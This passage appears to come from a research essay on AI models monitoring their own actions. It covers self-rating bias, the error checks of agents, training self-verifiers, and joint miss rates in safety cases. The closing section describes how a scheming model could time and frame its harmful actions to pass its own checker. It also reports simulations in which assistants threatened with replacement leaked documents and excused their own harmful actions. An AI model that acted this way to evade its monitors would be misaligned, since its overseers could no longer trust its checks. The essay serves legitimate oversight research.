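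Testing a monitor only on other models' work can overstate how well it checks its own. GPT-5 rated its own patches, and a standard set of software tests determined which ones worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5 almost always rated working patches above failing ones, with an AUROC of 0.99. That fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

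The difference between 0.99 and 0.89 is larger than it looks. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets a threshold that rejects 10% of working patches. The monitor then misses about 2% of failing patches at 0.99 and about a third at 0.89.

Khullar and colleagues found that giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce this bias. They recommend moving the action to a new context, which is easy and largely avoids it. But a new context leaves the model's beliefs unchanged, so the model can still repeat a misreading. The near-perfect baseline is unusual among studies of self-checking, and the tasks were simple, mostly single actions, so the fall in the score is better evidence than the baseline itself.

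### What ten agents missed

The ten terminal agents described earlier checked their work under more natural conditions, using commands and tests they chose themselves. The errors these checks flagged were usually real, but many wrong solutions still passed.

Error signals are reliable partly because they often come from another program. In one example, an agent ran a proof checker on its finished formal proof and fixed the step that the checker rejected. A passing result is weaker evidence, because it covers only what the agent thought to test.

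Luo and colleagues also published results for each agent, which can be used to estimate how often an agent was wrong and its first round of checks missed the error. The fourth column in the table gives this estimate, which is the product of the second and third columns.

| Agent | First solution wrong | Wrong solutions missed | Wrong and missed, of all solutions | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
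| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 30.3% | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75.2% | 37.2% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.4% | 51.1% | 30.3% | 67.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 42.2% | 21.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 50.4% | 25.6% | 75.5% |

The stronger agents made far fewer errors, but their checks missed a larger share of them, so the rate of missed errors barely changed. Across all ten agents, it stayed between 21% and 30%, although the share of first solutions that were wrong ranged from 51% to 88%. The stronger agents seem mainly to have avoided the kinds of error that checks catch anyway. That fits the earlier shirt example, in which a better model made fewer slips but just as many misreadings.

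However, the data don't separate slips from misreadings, and the remaining errors might be hard for any checker to find. Later work also corrected some of the missed errors. GPT-5.5, for example, failed only 21% of tasks in the end.

### Training a model to check itself

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it better at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then had the models judge another model's solutions. For the smallest model, training to solve raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the gains were 4.4 and 5.0 points, so training to judge had almost no advantage.

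Training the model to judge answers also made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve, and it used about a quarter as much text. But the researchers left out every problem on which all the model's sampled answers were wrong. Those problems are the most likely to involve errors that the model makes every time, so it got little practice at catching the errors that self-checking most often misses.

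Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used such problems and supplied outside information. Their starting point was that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution, but can find it when it also sees a correct one. They trained the model to give the feedback it would give with the correct solution, but without seeing that solution. On science problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, it got 1.5% right without checking, 2.1% with untrained self-checking and 21.0% with a trained checker. In mathematics, when the trained and untrained checkers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

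This method depended on the correct solutions, which revealed errors the model had missed on its own. The benefit carried over to new problems, which the model could check without a reference solution. However, someone still has to supply correct solutions for training, which is hardest for work that people can't easily check.

The examples should also include the model's own mistakes. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, demonstrate how to check and repair solutions, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the demonstrations. The trained model solved 33.3% of tasks when the demonstrations began with its own solutions and 29.2% when they began with GLM-5.2's. The difference is small and comes from only three evaluation runs of each version.

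Without outside information, training can make a checker worse. When a model learns from its own verdicts, it can raise its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Dash and colleagues trained a model this way on instructions a program can check, such as a length limit or a banned word. Its score on a benchmark of such instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. They attribute the drop to the checker drifting towards approving everything.

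Keeping the checker fixed prevented the drift but didn't solve the underlying problem. After 200 steps, the score was 73.8% with a frozen copy of the original model as judge, no better than at the start, compared with 82.4% when a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, was the judge. Adding correctly labelled examples and penalising approvals of failed responses made self-checking work to some extent. The best version reached 77.0%, but after only 100 steps, so it isn't exactly comparable with the GPT-OSS-20B result.

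Training on a model's most common answer carries a similar risk. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) concludes that this can work when the model's errors are scattered but should fail when many of them share a cause. In the medical feedback loop described earlier, false approvals left errors in place even without training.

### What a safety case would have to measure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a model checking itself, the most important number is the joint miss rate, the share of all cases in which the model makes an error and the check passes it:

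joint miss rate = P(the model makes an error) × P(the check passes it, given that this model made it)

The second probability has to be measured on the model's own errors. Using a rate measured on other errors assumes independence and can greatly understate the risk. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and gets 2,000 of them wrong, through 1,200 slips and 800 misreadings. In tests on other models' errors, its monitor missed 5%. On the agent's own errors, the monitor also misses 5% of the slips, but it makes 560 of the same misreadings itself and passes those errors every time it checks them. The developer then adds more checks by the same model.

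| Number of checks | Errors expected to pass if checks are independent | Errors that actually pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 620 |
| 2 | 5 | 563 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 560 |

The second check catches only 57 of the 620 errors that the first one misses, though it seems to make the system 20 times safer. As a result, the developer underestimates the number of missed errors by a factor of more than 100 with two checks, compared with about six with one.

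When each safeguard is already reliable, even a small shared cause of failure can account for most of the remaining risk, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains for the protection systems of particle accelerators. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates leaves out this risk because it assumes that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If they failed independently, five of them would all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

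Developers need a separate miss rate for each kind of error, because the mix of errors changes with the work. In the example, the monitor misses 31% of the agent's errors. If the agent moves to vaguer tasks and misreadings rise from 40% to 60% of its errors, the same monitor will miss 44%, even though it is no worse at catching either kind. Separate rates also help a developer choose a remedy. Running the answer as code catches many slips, but catching a misreading may require a document the model hasn't seen or a question to the user.

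The measurements should use the same model and prompt format as the product, including the action's position in the conversation. Something other than the model, such as a trusted set of tests or a human expert, has to determine which answers are wrong. This check should also cover a random sample of the answers that passed, because a list of known errors contains only those that somebody noticed. Both OpenAI's known bugs and Anthropic's 52 overeager actions have this limitation.

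Measuring how often a monitor misses rare errors takes a lot of data. If a monitor catches all 300 errors in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of errors like those. In the example above, misreadings occur in 0.8% of actions, so finding 300 of them would require grading about 37,500 actions. The developer also has to count how many correct actions the monitor blocks, because a monitor could catch every error by blocking every action. Retraining the agent or the monitor can change these rates.

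Joint counts are simple to report once the data exist. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic gives enough figures to work out that the automatic reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands and that testers approved 110 of those. If the two had failed independently, testers would have approved about 100. A system that blocked a command whenever either the reviewer or the tester objected would still have missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer alone. The researchers had inserted these commands, so the counts don't show how the reviewer handles an agent's own errors.

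### Mistakes and intent

All these miss rates describe errors that the model presumably didn't intend. In describing the threats to its coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions and honest mistakes from the actions of a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. It tuned the reviewer on overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them, and said it did not currently see misaligned actions in practice.

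A checker passes an honest mistake when it doesn't recognise the mistake. If the same model had caused harm deliberately, its checker might understand what the action did and approve it because it shared the goal. The checker might also object, if the goal depended on something it never saw in the conversation that led to the action. The miss rate for honest mistakes doesn't show which would happen, so a monitor that caught 99% of a model's mistakes could, in principle, pass all of its deliberately harmful acts or none of them.

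A model that intended harm might choose when to act and how to present the action, partly according to what it expected the checker to approve. Its harmful actions would then not be a random sample of its past errors, so multiplying the model's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate would give a poor estimate of the risk, even if both rates were accurate.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's reviewer of agent actions stopped 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. But they warn that it should not be treated as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions.

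Changing the representation has the same limit. A picture or a translation may help a model notice something it overlooked, but that doesn't address actions the model meant to take. Its checker may recognise such an action in any form clear enough to judge.

A lenient verdict is also not evidence that a model intended harm. Khullar and colleagues found that models excused their own harmful actions, but the researchers had little reason to think the models were scheming. Some of the actions came from simulations in which an AI assistant, threatened with replacement, could leak confidential documents. Such actions are closer to misconduct than a failed patch is, but the researchers had designed the simulations to provoke them. The results show how the models rated the actions, but not whether the models had intended harm.
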